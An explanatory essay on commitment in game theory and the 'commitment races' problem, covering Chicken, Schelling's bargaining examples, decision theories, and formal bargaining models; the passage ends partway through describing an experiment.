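# Commitment races, and whether commitment-based reasoning survives social enforcement

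## What is a commitment, and why can it help to give up options?

A commitment is a step that makes a later action certain or much more likely, even if that action would then be against the agent's interests. For example, a person might sign a contract with a penalty clause, or a general might burn the bridge behind his own army. Commitments matter because other people respond to them. A seller treats a buyer who cannot raise his offer differently from one who would merely prefer not to. Economists and bargaining theorists studied commitment first, and philosophers and researchers on artificial agents have since taken it up. Commitments can cause trouble when several parties each gain by binding themselves before the others do. They may all commit too early and to conflicting demands, a situation called a commitment race.

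### Games and equilibria

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy is an action, or a plan for every circumstance in which the player might have to act. Payoffs are numbers that express how much each player values each outcome. They cover everything a player cares about, including any pride or sympathy the player feels.

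The game of Chicken is the standard example for commitments. Two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road, and each can Swerve or go Straight. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the driver whose choices label the rows.

| | Other driver Swerves | Other driver goes Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others do. If the other driver will Swerve, the best response is Straight, which gives a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If the other driver will go Straight, the best response is Swerve, which gives 1 instead of 0. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives the usual reason for caring about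 equilibria, which is that if everyone believed any other prediction, at least one player would rationally do something else.

Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In each, one driver goes Straight and the other Swerves. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which they go Straight, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. A player is willing to randomise only if both actions are worth the same to her, so the odds follow from setting the two expected payoffs equal. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver goes Straight. Then:

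- Swerve is worth 2(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 2 − *p*
- Straight is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 3 − 3*p*

These are equal when *p* = 1/2. The game is symmetric, so each driver goes Straight half the time and has an expected payoff of 1.5, and they crash in a quarter of all encounters (1/2 × 1/2). A driver may act on a private mood or worry instead of a coin toss, and the other driver faces the same odds as long as he cannot see it.

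How often the players collide depends on the payoffs. Myerson describes a game similar to Chicken in which two people can each claim an asset or defer. A lone claimant gets *V*, rival claimants each lose *c* in a fight, and in the mixed equilibrium each claims with probability *V*/(*V* + *c*). With his suggested values of *V* = 99 and *c* = 1, they fight about 98 percent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of zero.

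If both drivers Swerved, they would get 2 each instead of the 1.5 each gets in the mixed equilibrium. That would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. But both Swerving is not an equilibrium, since each driver would then do better by going Straight. In other games the better outcome is an equilibrium, but players can still fail to reach it. Myerson describes a game in which two players get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive, while a friendly player who meets an aggressive one gets 0. If each expects the other to be aggressive, neither can do better by being friendly alone.

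### Why fewer options can be better

An extra option does no harm to someone who chooses alone and chooses well, because she can ignore it. The familiar exception is self-control, as when a dieter bets that he will not eat cake. In a game, an extra option can hurt a player because the others consider her options before choosing what to do.

Suppose one driver in Chicken speeds up until she can no longer turn, and the other driver sees this. Her Swerve row is now removed from the payoff table. The other driver gets 1 if he Swerves and 0 if he goes Straight, so he Swerves. She gets 3, twice her expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium. The result is the same as if she had moved first and he had responded.

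She gains only if he knows that she can no longer Swerve. If he doesn't know, he still goes Straight half the time. Her expected payoff is then half of 3, or 1.5, the same as before, but the chance of a crash has doubled to one half.

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this point. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and that weakness is therefore often strength. The essay became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In a short 1993 note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding treatise of game theory, not from the treatise itself.

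His main example is a house. A buyer values it at 20,000 dollars and would like to pay 16,000, but the seller knows how much he values it and can hold out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than 16,000, and he will forfeit 5,000 if he pays more. At any higher price, the forfeit would exceed his gain of less than 4,000, so he would rather walk away and no longer has to bluff. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller accepts 16,000 unless angry enough to keep the house out of spite.

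A negotiator can also gain from lacking the authority to make concessions. Schelling describes union officials who want 2 dollars, expect an offer of 1.60, and stir up their members until the members would throw out anyone who came back with less than 2 dollars. Because the officials have lost control of the union, management cannot hope to talk them down. A government has the same advantage over its negotiating partners when its legislature has fixed its position by law and will not meet again before the talks end.

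Schelling also treats a commitment as a penalty that an agent attaches to every action but one. The other actions remain possible, so the penalty must be larger than what she would gain by choosing one of them. In Chicken, a driver facing a car that will not turn gains 1 by Swerving instead of going Straight. A fine of more than 1 for Swerving will keep her going Straight, but if the fine is one half, she will still Swerve and lose half of her gain.

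Schelling acknowledged that the tactic has limits. The seller of the house can look for the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at 16,000 so that the third party collects nothing. People and nations have no simple, universal device for binding themselves, so who can do it, and how convincingly, depends mostly on institutions. Both sides may also try to commit. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, so that the first firm offer wins. If its members bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer on signing, both may sign before either letter arrives, in which case there is no sale.

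### Dividing 10 dollars

The second standard case is closer to ordinary bargaining. Two parties can share 10 dollars, and each names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each party gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, both get nothing.

Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium. The best response to a demand of 9 is 1, and the best response to a demand of 5 is 5. The theory therefore rules out very little, and people need some other way to settle on one division. They might use what Schelling called a focal point, a feature of the situation or its history that leads everyone to expect the same equilibrium. An even split is an obvious candidate. Another way is commitment. A party that visibly binds itself to demand 9 leaves the other a choice between 1 dollar and nothing. If both parties do this, their demands total 18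 dollars when only 10 are available, and both get nothing.

In the ultimatum game, two players divide the same 10 dollars, but they move in turn. A proposer offers a division, and a responder accepts or refuses it. If he refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder is a best-responder, meaning an agent that always takes the action with the best expected consequences from now on, regardless of what led to the present choice. If he values only money, he will accept 1 dollar because it is better than nothing. A proposer who knows this and can offer only whole dollars offers 1 and keeps 9.

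### Threats, warnings and promises

The responder could do better by declaring that he will refuse anything under 9 dollars, provided the proposer believes him. She would then offer 9 and keep 1. His declaration is a threat in Schelling's strict sense, which means declaring that you will respond to some event in a way you would prefer not to once it happens. Unlike an ordinary commitment to an action, a threat fixes a reaction and leaves the other side to move first.

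Schelling reserved the word "warning" for a statement of what one would want to do anyway. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, while telling him that one will shoot is a threat. The same sentence can be either, depending on what the speaker wants. A responder who would really rather have nothing than an insulting dollar is giving a warning when he says so, and the proposer is better off for hearing it. A binding commitment can also turn a threat into a warning. If the responder has signed a contract that fines him 20 dollars for accepting less than 9, he would now rather reject such an offer, so telling the proposer about the contract is in effect a warning.

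Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the other side. If a responder refuses an offer of 8 dollars, he loses 8 and the proposer loses only 2. His threat to refuse still succeeds if she is sure he would do it, because then he never has to. Whether a threat works depends on whether it is credible, meaning that the other side believes it because the agent will in fact carry it out. The harm to the threatener does matter once people can make mistakes, as Schelling allowed, because a committed agent must carry out a threat that someone fails to hear or heed.

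A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can hold the agent to it or release him. Schelling points out that a corporation can borrow money only because it can be sued, though that liability looks like a burden. In another of his examples, a kidnapper would like to free his prisoner, but only if the prisoner can bind himself to silence. Both would gain, yet they may be unable to arrange it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem for self-driving cars, where one car may be willing to let another into its lane only if the second commits to crossing the lane and not staying in it. Threats often need promises to work. The threat of relentless pursuit will not make spies come forward unless they also expect immunity when they do.

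Credibility was a hard problem for game theory. In the ultimatum game, "offer 5" together with "refuse anything under 5" is a Nash equilibrium, because a proposer who expects lower offers to be refused does best to offer 5, and the responder then never has to refuse. But a best-responder who received an offer of 1 would take it, so the threat to refuse isn't credible. According to Myerson, Schelling's examples showed theorists that reducing every game to a single simultaneous choice of plans lost something essential, and his work helped prompt later theories that account for timing and information.

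### Two accounts of rational choice

A contract or a speeding car changes an agent's external circumstances. An agent might get the same advantage merely by being the sort that carries out its threats and promises. Whether it can depends partly on what makes a choice rational, and philosophers have two main theories of that. Both recommend the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but they differ over which probabilities to use.

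Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action expected to cause the best results, holding fixed whatever the action cannot influence. In Chicken, a driver who follows this theory treats the other driver's choice as independent of her own, even if he is an exact copy of her. She goes Straight whenever she thinks he will probably Swerve.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability given that action. Against an exact copy of herself, she Swerves, because Swerving is evidence that the copy will Swerve too, while going Straight is evidence that they will crash.

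Neither theory forbids binding oneself in advance. A disposition with no outside enforcement is a harder case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses one using Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which visibly holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition beforehand to take only the closed box. She will still say that once the boxes are on the table, the rational act is to take both, because the prediction has already been made and the extra thousand is there either way.

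The responder with 1 dollar in front of him is in a similar position. He would have benefited from visibly becoming someone who refuses small offers before this one was made, but refusing it now only costs him a dollar. Commitment-based reasoning means choosing now what you would earlier have wanted to bind yourself to do, so an agent that reasons this way refuses the dollar. Updateless decision theories turn this idea into a general rule.

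## What is a commitment race?

In the 10-dollar game, committing to demand 9 dollars helps only while the other party is still free to respond. Each party would therefore like to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. A commitment race occurs when several agents are all in this position. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) set out the problem in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post on an online forum for AI alignment research. He was mainly worried about AI systems that can rewrite their own code, but most of the argument applies to any agents that can bind themselves and learn about each other.

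### The argument step by step

The argument concerns best-responders, which Kokotajlo calls "consequentialists". It runs as follows:

1. A best-responder yields to a commitment it learns of whenever yielding is better for it than resisting.
2. A best-responder also exploits others who yield. It will threaten them, or demand nearly everything, if it expects them to give in and not retaliate.
3. When two best-responders meet, the one that commits before learning of any commitment by the other can therefore get most of what is at stake.
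4. So each wants to commit as early as it can.
5. An agent that commits early knows little about whom it will meet or what they will have committed to.
6. Two commitments made in this ignorance can clash, and then neither agent can back down.

Kokotajlo calls best-responders "cowards" because they yield and "bullies" because they exploit, and traces both behaviors to their indifference to history. A best-responder offered 1 dollar does not care that the offer is so low only because the proposer set out to exploit it. Kokotajlo excludes agents that count "giving in to a bully" as a bad consequence in itself, since a definition that loose would make everyone a consequentialist. He allows that a best-responder will resist a schoolyard bully if handing over its lunch money would invite more bullying. But he claims that the stakes are sometimes too high, or reputation too weak, for this to matter,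 and he gives several reasons to expect that of AI systems in particular.

The argument also depends on what the agents know, because an early commitment helps only if the other side learns of it in time to adjust. One reader of the post suggested that a driver in Chicken could therefore put on a blindfold. The other driver would then gain nothing by throwing out his steering wheel, because she couldn't see him do it. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is also a commitment, because the driver binds herself to act on what she already believes and hopes the other driver will notice and adapt. The drivers might then race to put on blindfolds.

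Finally, the argument assumes that agents have a way to make commitments that hold and that others can check. People mostly lack one. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't bind herself to do it. An AI system that can alter its own code and show others the result might be able to make binding commitments.

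### What "first" means

In this argument, committing first means committing first in logical time, which is the order in which agents' decisions depend on one another through reasoning or prediction. This order can differ from clock order. Suppose Ann and Ben play the 10-dollar game by post. Ann sends her demand on Monday, and Ben sends his on Tuesday, before hers arrives. Ann has dealt with Ben for years and is sure that he will demand 9 whatever happens, so she asks for 1. Ben was first in logical time because Ann based her decision on a prediction of his, while he decided independently of hers.

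The term "logical time" comes from a group of decision theorists that included Abram Demski, who introduced it to a wider audience in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). He offered it as an informal aid to intuition and asked readers not to take it too seriously. In one of his examples, a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and moves another piece. Her real move depends on the imaginary game, so it comes later in logical time. Similarly, anyone who predicts an event is trying to be logically later than it. Two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be later, which Demski says may be unwise, since in Chicken it is better to be earlier.

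Sometimes the choices may have no clear order. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that game theorists call two choices simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the other's action. It contrasts these with games where each player hands the decision to a computer program that can read the other programs' code. Each program can then try to make its choice depend on the other's. Demski finds a similar loop in the Nash equilibrium, where each player responds to the other as if the other had already chosen. He leaves open whether such loops make sense or are a flaw in the theory.

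### Why knowing more can hurt

An agent that is better at predicting its opponent can end up with less. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts a 2011 version of the 10-dollar game, in which a human and an artificial agent each write down a demand, a whole number from 0 to 10. The agent can simulate the human completely. In the original version the agent follows an updateless decision theory, but suppose instead that it makes the best response to whatever the human demands. If the human writes *n*, the agent will write 10 − *n*. A human who understands this writes 9 and leaves the agent 1.

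If the agent couldn't simulate the human, he would have to guess its number, and writing 9 would be risky. He might well write 5 instead, in which case the agent's ability to predict him would have cost it 4 dollars.

Extra information, like an extra option, does no harm to someone who chooses alone. It hurts the agent here because the human knows the agent will have it. If he wrongly believed that the agent could not simulate him, he would have no special reason to write 9, and the agent could only gain by looking. The agent can't easily escape by deciding not to look, because it would also have to convince the human that it hadn't looked. Otherwise he will still write 9, and if the agent writes 5, both get nothing.

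Being logically later is often an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who foresees the other's move always wins, and a general wants to know the enemy's plans without revealing his own. Players have an incentive to be logically first in games such as Chicken, where a player benefits when the other side foresees her move and adjusts to it.

### Two standards of fairness

The agents in a commitment race need not be greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

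He gives no numbers, but a simple case shows how the two standards differ. Two farms share 10 units of water, and each unit is worth the same to either farm. The large farm gets *x* units and the small farm gets *y*, so *x* + *y* can be at most 10. The small farm's tank holds only 5 units, so *y* can be at most 5. If the farms can't agree, neither gets any water.

The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, measured from what they would get without an agreement. Here that product is *xy*, which is 25 at (5, 5), 24 at (6, 4), and keeps falling as the large farm's share grows. The small farm cannot take more than 5, so the Nash solution is (5, 5).

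The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. The large farm could get at most 10 and the small farm at most 5, so the large farm should get twice as much. If *x* is the large farm's share and *y* is the small farm's, then *x* = 2*y* and *x* + *y* = 10, so *y* = 10/3, or about 3.33, and *x* is about 6.67. Each farm gets two thirds of its maximum.

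Both standards are reasonable. The small farm can argue that an equal split would be fair if its tank were bigger, and that the tank's limit only rules out divisions it isn't asking for. The large farm can argue that the small farm can hope to get less from the water, and that both should give up the same proportion of what they could hope to get.

Suppose each farm has committed to the standard that favours it. The large farm insists on 6.67 units and the small farm on 5, but there are only 10 to share. Because their demands exceed the total by 1.67 units, they lose all 10. If each has also promised to punish bullies, they lose even more, because each sees the other's demand as bullying and its own as self-defence.

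If the two farms had committed to the same standard, whichever it was, their demands would have added up to 10. If each had chosen the standard that favours the other, they would have asked for only 8.33 and left some water unused. The two standards agree whenever the situation is symmetric. Without the limit on the tank, for example, both recommend (5, 5). Agents that tested their ideas of fairness only on symmetric cases could therefore commit to different standards without noticing that they differ.

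### A collective action problem about timing

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may have to commit before they are wise enough to foresee this outcome and choose better commitments. They would all be better off if they all learned more about the world and each other first, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either end the game or let it continue. Suppose the pot starts at 4 dollars and doubles each time a player continues. Whoever ends the game takes three quarters of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. The first player gets 3 dollars if she ends the game immediately, but only 2 (a quarter of 8) if she continues and the other player ends it on the next turn. So she should stop now if she expects him to stop next. If both know which turn is the last, whoever has that turn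 will stop there, so the other player will stop one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. They end up with 3 dollars and 1 dollar, although even the smaller share of a 16-dollar pot would be 4. In a commitment race, continuing the game corresponds to thinking for longer, and ending it to making a commitment.

Another reader objected that this ignores the disadvantages of a commitment for the agent that makes it. A bound agent can't act on anything it learns afterwards, and an agent that cares about consequences can care about distant ones. People can break an oath if they accept the damage to their reputation, so an agent that could not break its commitments should be far more reluctant to make them. On this view the race is mainly about knowledge, and the winner is the agent that can best predict which commitments it won't regret.

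The game of Chicken from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much flexibility would have to be worth. Suppose a driver must decide whether to commit to going Straight, and there is a probability *q* that the other driver has already committed to the same thing. If he hasn't, he will see her commitment and Swerve. If neither commits, they play the ordinary game, which is worth 1.5 to each. Let *f* be the value of the flexibility she gives up. Then:

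- committing is worth 3(1 − *q*) − *f*
- waiting is worth 1*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*), because she will Swerve if he has committed

With *f* = 0, she should commit if *q* is below 0.6. With *f* = 0.5, she should commit only if *q* is below 0.4. If *f* is 1.5 or more, she should never commit. So the objection is right that a large enough penalty for lost flexibility would stop the race.

Kokotajlo had already granted in the post that agents would weigh the urge to commit against the benefit of learning more. He replied to the reader that individual agents will still commit earlier than is best for the group. He also denied that knowledge always brings power, because an ignorant agent may commit to war unless others accept a plan that benefits it, and a better-informed best-responder will then accept the plan.

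This reply seems right about the direction of the pressure. A driver who commits early counts the damage a crash would do to her, but not to the other driver. But the reply doesn't show that the pressure is strong, and the post doesn't estimate how much agents would gain by being first or lose by being inflexible. Kokotajlo described his claims as "weakly held" and said he wasn't certain the problem was a big one, though in a September 2020 note he ranked it among the most important things to think about.

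### Where the idea came from

Schelling's letter-writers were already in a commitment race, since they might both sign binding offers before either offer arrived. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined people who exploit others by always carrying out their threats. Online discussions of decision theory added the idea that agents might race by reasoning about each other. Kokotajlo first dated these discussions to 2016, then corrected the date to 2009.

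One puzzle from August 2009 uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Here, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. A host has built two AI players that choose as if their decision also determined the decision of any player that reasons as they do. You design a third player, and the host's two players read its code. The host then picks two of the three at random to play, without telling them who their opponent is.

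Suppose your player always defects. Each of the host's two players has an even chance of facing its twin or your player. If it cooperates, so will its twin, and it can expect (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. If it defects, so will its twin, and it gets 1. So it cooperates, and your player gets 6 whenever the host picks it. If you had submitted a player that reasons like the other two, everyone would have cooperated and yours would have got 5. The cruder player does better because the more sophisticated players adapt to it.

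The participants, who included Wei Dai, an early proponent of updateless decision theory, then asked which of two such agents moves first. One suggested answer was that it depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B moves first, because B can treat A's decision as a response while A has to take B's as given. This would let the agent with less computing power move first. One participant found that suspicious, since a rational agent should never regret having more computing power when it can always use less. He also thought that if both agents want to be first, probably neither will be. The reply was that if agents reason alike, then when one decides to think less, its opponents may decide the same. The participants did not settle the question.

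Later work connected the problem to updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier prior, even after it learns facts that favour another action. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments at once, and argues that best-responders have strong reasons to become updateless as soon as possible. He credits Dai, Demski and Scott Garrabrant with earlier descriptions of this form of the race.

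*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains part of the difficulty. In simple models, an agent knows all of logic and mathematics from the start and learns only by observing the world. It can choose in advance what to do after every possible observation, and its later selves just follow the plan. Real agents also learn by thinking, for example when they work out what another agent's program will do. The early self can't plan for every such discovery, so it has to hand control to a later self that is more capable and that it doesn't fully understand.

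Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, also from 2017, explores letting an agent choose its policy from an early state of ignorance. Someone then has to decide how early, because an agent may choose badly if it chooses too soon, but if it waits, it may already have worked out what others will do and started adapting to them. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to choose early is greatest when agents have no contact and bargain only by predicting one another, because others can then respond to an agent's thoughts and it cannot bluff. When he first read about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to bind himself to it.

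## When do formal models predict that both sides commit and both lose?

Whether a driver in Chicken should commit to going Straight depends on how likely the other driver is to have done the same. The previous section took that probability as given, but we can calculate it if both drivers reason alike, because each must then expect the other to commit as often as she does.

### Chicken with a commitment stage

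Suppose each driver first chooses either to wait or to commit to going Straight, and neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. Commitments always hold, and a driver who waited will Swerve if the other has committed. If both waited, they play the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, which is worth 1.5 to each.

| | Other driver commits | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
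| Wait | 1, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is also a game of Chicken, but mutual restraint is worth 1.5 instead of 2. Committing and waiting are equally good when the other driver commits with probability 0.6, as in the previous section's calculation without a value for flexibility. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver therefore commits with probability 0.6 and has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

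Both drivers commit in 36 percent of encounters, and these always end in a crash. Both wait in another 16 percent and crash in a quarter of those, which adds 4 percentage points. Being able to commit therefore raises the crash rate from 25 to 40 percent and lowers each driver's expected payoff from 1.5 to 1.2.

The loss doesn't depend on these numbers. A driver who waits gets 1.5 if the other waits too, but only 1 if the other commits, so waiting averages less than 1.5. Committing yields the same average as waiting in this equilibrium, so it also falls short of 1.5. More destructive crashes make the drivers more careful but don't reverse the result. If a crash gave each driver −8 instead of 0, they would crash in 1 percent of ordinary games. With a commitment stage, each would commit about 11 percent of the time, they would crash in about 2 percent of encounters, and their expected payoffs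 would fall from 1.90 to 1.80.

The game also has two asymmetric equilibria, in which one driver commits and the other waits. The committed driver gets 3 but would get 1.5 by waiting, and the other gets 1 but would get 0 by committing. They never crash, and their payoffs add up to 4, compared with 3 in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken. If they tossed a coin in public to decide who may commit, each would get 2 on average, as much as if both always Swerved. Commitment is harmful here only when the drivers fail to settle which of them commits.

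### Choosing when to move

Economists have asked whether the players can settle this themselves by choosing when to act. Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky (1990) compared two versions of this choice in a model of competing firms. In one version, each firm announces only whether it will move early or late. If their choices differ, the late mover sees what the early mover did.

In Chicken, each driver does better by announcing an early move, whatever the other driver announces. Moving early gives 3 instead of 1.5 if the other driver moves late, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other driver moves early. Both therefore move early, and neither sees the other's action in time to respond. They end up playing ordinary Chicken for 1.5 each, the same as they would get without a choice of timing.

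In the other version, a player can move early only by choosing its action, and it doesn't know whether the other player is waiting. The commitment stage above works this way. The additional crashes happen when both drivers bind themselves before knowing whether the other is doing the same.

Differences between the players can help them settle who leads. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens (1999) studied two firms with different production costs that each decide whether to commit to an output early. They used risk dominance, a criterion that favours the equilibrium that is safer to play when each side is unsure what the other expects. Committing is riskier for the high-cost firm, so the criterion selects the low-cost firm as leader. The same reasoning would let the driver of the sturdier car go Straight. But both drivers have to know whose car is sturdier and use the same criterion, and it could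 not pick a leader if the cars were identical.

### Cheap commitments in bargaining

In bargaining, a party that commits also has to decide how much to demand. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) showed that small costs of committing undermine the solution in which both parties commit to an even split. A simplified version of the model shows why.

Two negotiators divide 10 dollars. Before they talk, each either pays a small cost *k* to commit to a demand or stays flexible. A flexible negotiator accepts whatever a committed opponent leaves her, even nothing. Two flexible negotiators split the money equally.

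1. Nobody commits to 5 dollars or less. A negotiator who stays flexible gets at least as much and saves the cost.
2. Any commitment is therefore for more than 5 dollars, and any two commitments clash.
3. A commitment then succeeds only against a flexible opponent, who will accept anything. So anyone who commits demands all 10 dollars.

As in Chicken, there are two equilibria in which one side commits and the other gives way, though here the side that commits takes everything. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each side commits with the same probability *c*. Committing is then worth 10(1 − *c*) − *k* and staying flexible is worth 5(1 − *c*), so the two are equal when 1 − *c* = *k*/5. If committing costs 10 cents, each negotiator commits 98 percent of the time. They reach no agreement in 96 percent of cases, and each expects to gain only 10 cents.

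Conflict gets worse when committing takes less out of a negotiator's payoff. In Chicken, a driver who waits gets at least 1, so each driver has some reason to hold back. But a flexible negotiator who meets a committed one gets nothing, so her only reason not to commit is the amount it would take out of her payoff.

The two economists' 2008 article also covers commitments that sometimes fail. Suppose an attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a negotiator whose attempt fails becomes flexible. With *k* still at 10 cents, the expected payoffs in dollars are:

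| | Opponent attempts to commit | Opponent stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to commit | 0.85 | 9.40 |
| Stay flexible | 0.50 | 5.00 |

Attempting to commit is now better in both columns, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both negotiators attempt to commit, both succeed 81 percent of the time, and each expects 85 cents instead of 5 dollars. If commitments never failed, a negotiator who expected the other to commit would do better to stay flexible and save the cost of committing. A small chance that the other's commitment fails gives her a reason to commit anyway, which removes the equilibria in which one side gives way.

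These results depend on how commitments fail. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) explains that in the 2008 model, a random device either holds a negotiator to her demand or forces her to back down, with the same odds for every demand. In an earlier draft (2011), Dutta doubted that anything would force a negotiator to back down regardless of what the other side does. If both negotiators are free to back down and one does, the other has no reason to back down too.

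The model also lets negotiators commit only once, before they talk. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, drop that assumption. Their negotiators can bargain indefinitely, their commitments decay at random, and anyone uncommitted can commit again. Both sides still begin with incompatible commitments, but they agree once one of these decays, so they lose time instead of the whole surplus. The terms become more equal when commitments decay faster. Larger groups may also face delay. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, attribute inefficient delay to the unanimity rule, in a model where each member can declare a minimum share it requires for its vote.

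### When backing down has an unknown cost

Vincent Crawford (1982) wrote the first formal model of Schelling's argument, in which negotiators can choose to back down. Two negotiators announce demands at the same time, before either knows how much she would lose by backing down. For example, a union leader may not know how angry her members will be if she settles for less. If the demands are incompatible, each negotiator learns how much she would lose, but not how much the other would, and then decides whether to stand firm or accept the other's offer.

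Dutta reproduces Crawford's main result in a slightly simpler model. Backing down costs a negotiator either nothing or more than the whole sum at stake, and in the second case the negotiator is locked in. If both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains. Dutta proves that if the chance of being locked in is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

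Suppose the sum is 10 dollars and each negotiator has an independent 40 percent chance of being locked in. If both demand 5, they agree at once. Now suppose one of them demands 7.50 instead, and each negotiator who is free to back down does so. The one who raised her demand gets:

- 6.25 if both are free (36 percent)
- 7.50 if only she is locked in (24 percent)
- 5 if only he is locked in (24 percent)
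- nothing if both are locked in (16 percent)

She averages 5.25 dollars, more than the 5 she would get from an even split. If he is free, he backs down, because that earns him 3.25 dollars on average and standing firm earns him 3. So the even split is not an equilibrium. Dutta constructs an equilibrium in which both demand 7 dollars, both end with nothing 16 percent of the time, and each expects 4.20 dollars.

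A higher chance of being locked in makes this gamble less attractive. At 80 percent, a negotiator who makes an incompatible demand has a 64 percent chance of losing everything, so an even split is an equilibrium. But there is still a bad equilibrium, in which both demand 9 dollars and expect 1.80 dollars each. In this model, some conflict is unavoidable when commitments are weak. The parties can avoid it when commitments are strong, but it does more damage if they don't.

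Dutta's own contribution is to show how much the prediction depends on the all-or-nothing costs. He lets the costs take any value in a range and assumes that both parties learn both costs, with a tiny error, after they make their demands. He argues that this fits many public disputes, such as the one in 2011 between the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. The two sides made incompatible demands without being sure whom the public would support. Opinion polls and rallies soon made it clear that Hazare would lose more by retreating, and the government backed down.

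With intermediate costs, a high demand can strengthen the other side. Suppose one party demands 9 of the 10 dollars, the other demands 6, and retreating turns out to cost each of them 2. If the party that demanded 6 accepts the remaining 1 dollar, it ends up 1 dollar worse off than with no agreement, so it stands firm. The party that demanded 9 can accept 4 dollars and keep 2 after paying the cost, so it retreats. Each party therefore wants to make the lower of two incompatible demands. Dutta proves that disagreement cannot occur in equilibrium when both parties face the same cost. If their costs are independent, it cannot occur as long as high costs are at least as likely as they would be if every level were equally likely.

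*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a later paper by Dutta, builds on the same idea. Dutta finds that "familiar bargainers", who would not stick to a plan if another were better for both, agree immediately. The model also has equilibria in which other bargainers agree only after a delay.

### Commitments that are certain and free

If commitments are certain, free and permanent, they need not make anyone worse off. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, cite general results from 2009, by Ludovic Renou and by Sophie Bade and colleagues, showing that every equilibrium outcome of the original game is still available. Once each player commits to its part of the old equilibrium, nobody can influence the others by committing to something else. In Chicken, even the mixed equilibrium would remain available if both drivers could bind themselves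 to act on a coin toss. The commitment stage above doesn't offer that option, so waiting for a payoff of 1.5 fails, since either driver could get 3 by committing to go Straight.

These results show that the old outcomes remain possible, but not that players will reach them. The usefulness of a commitment depends on the game. In the game from the first section, where two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive ones get 20 each, a player who visibly commits to being friendly gives the other a reason to be friendly too. Both can make this commitment without clashing, so a race to commit would do no harm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player who commits to cooperating leaves the other free to defect. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) notes that no unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation there, though conditional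 ones can.

Chlaß and Miettinen ran an experiment with commitments that were certain to hold. A proposer and a responder divided 12 euros in an ultimatum game, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. In another, both players could commit at the same time without seeing each other's choice. If players cared only about money, the responder in the first version should demand 10 euros. The proposer should gain nothing from committing, because she makes the final offer and can adapt it to the responder's demand.

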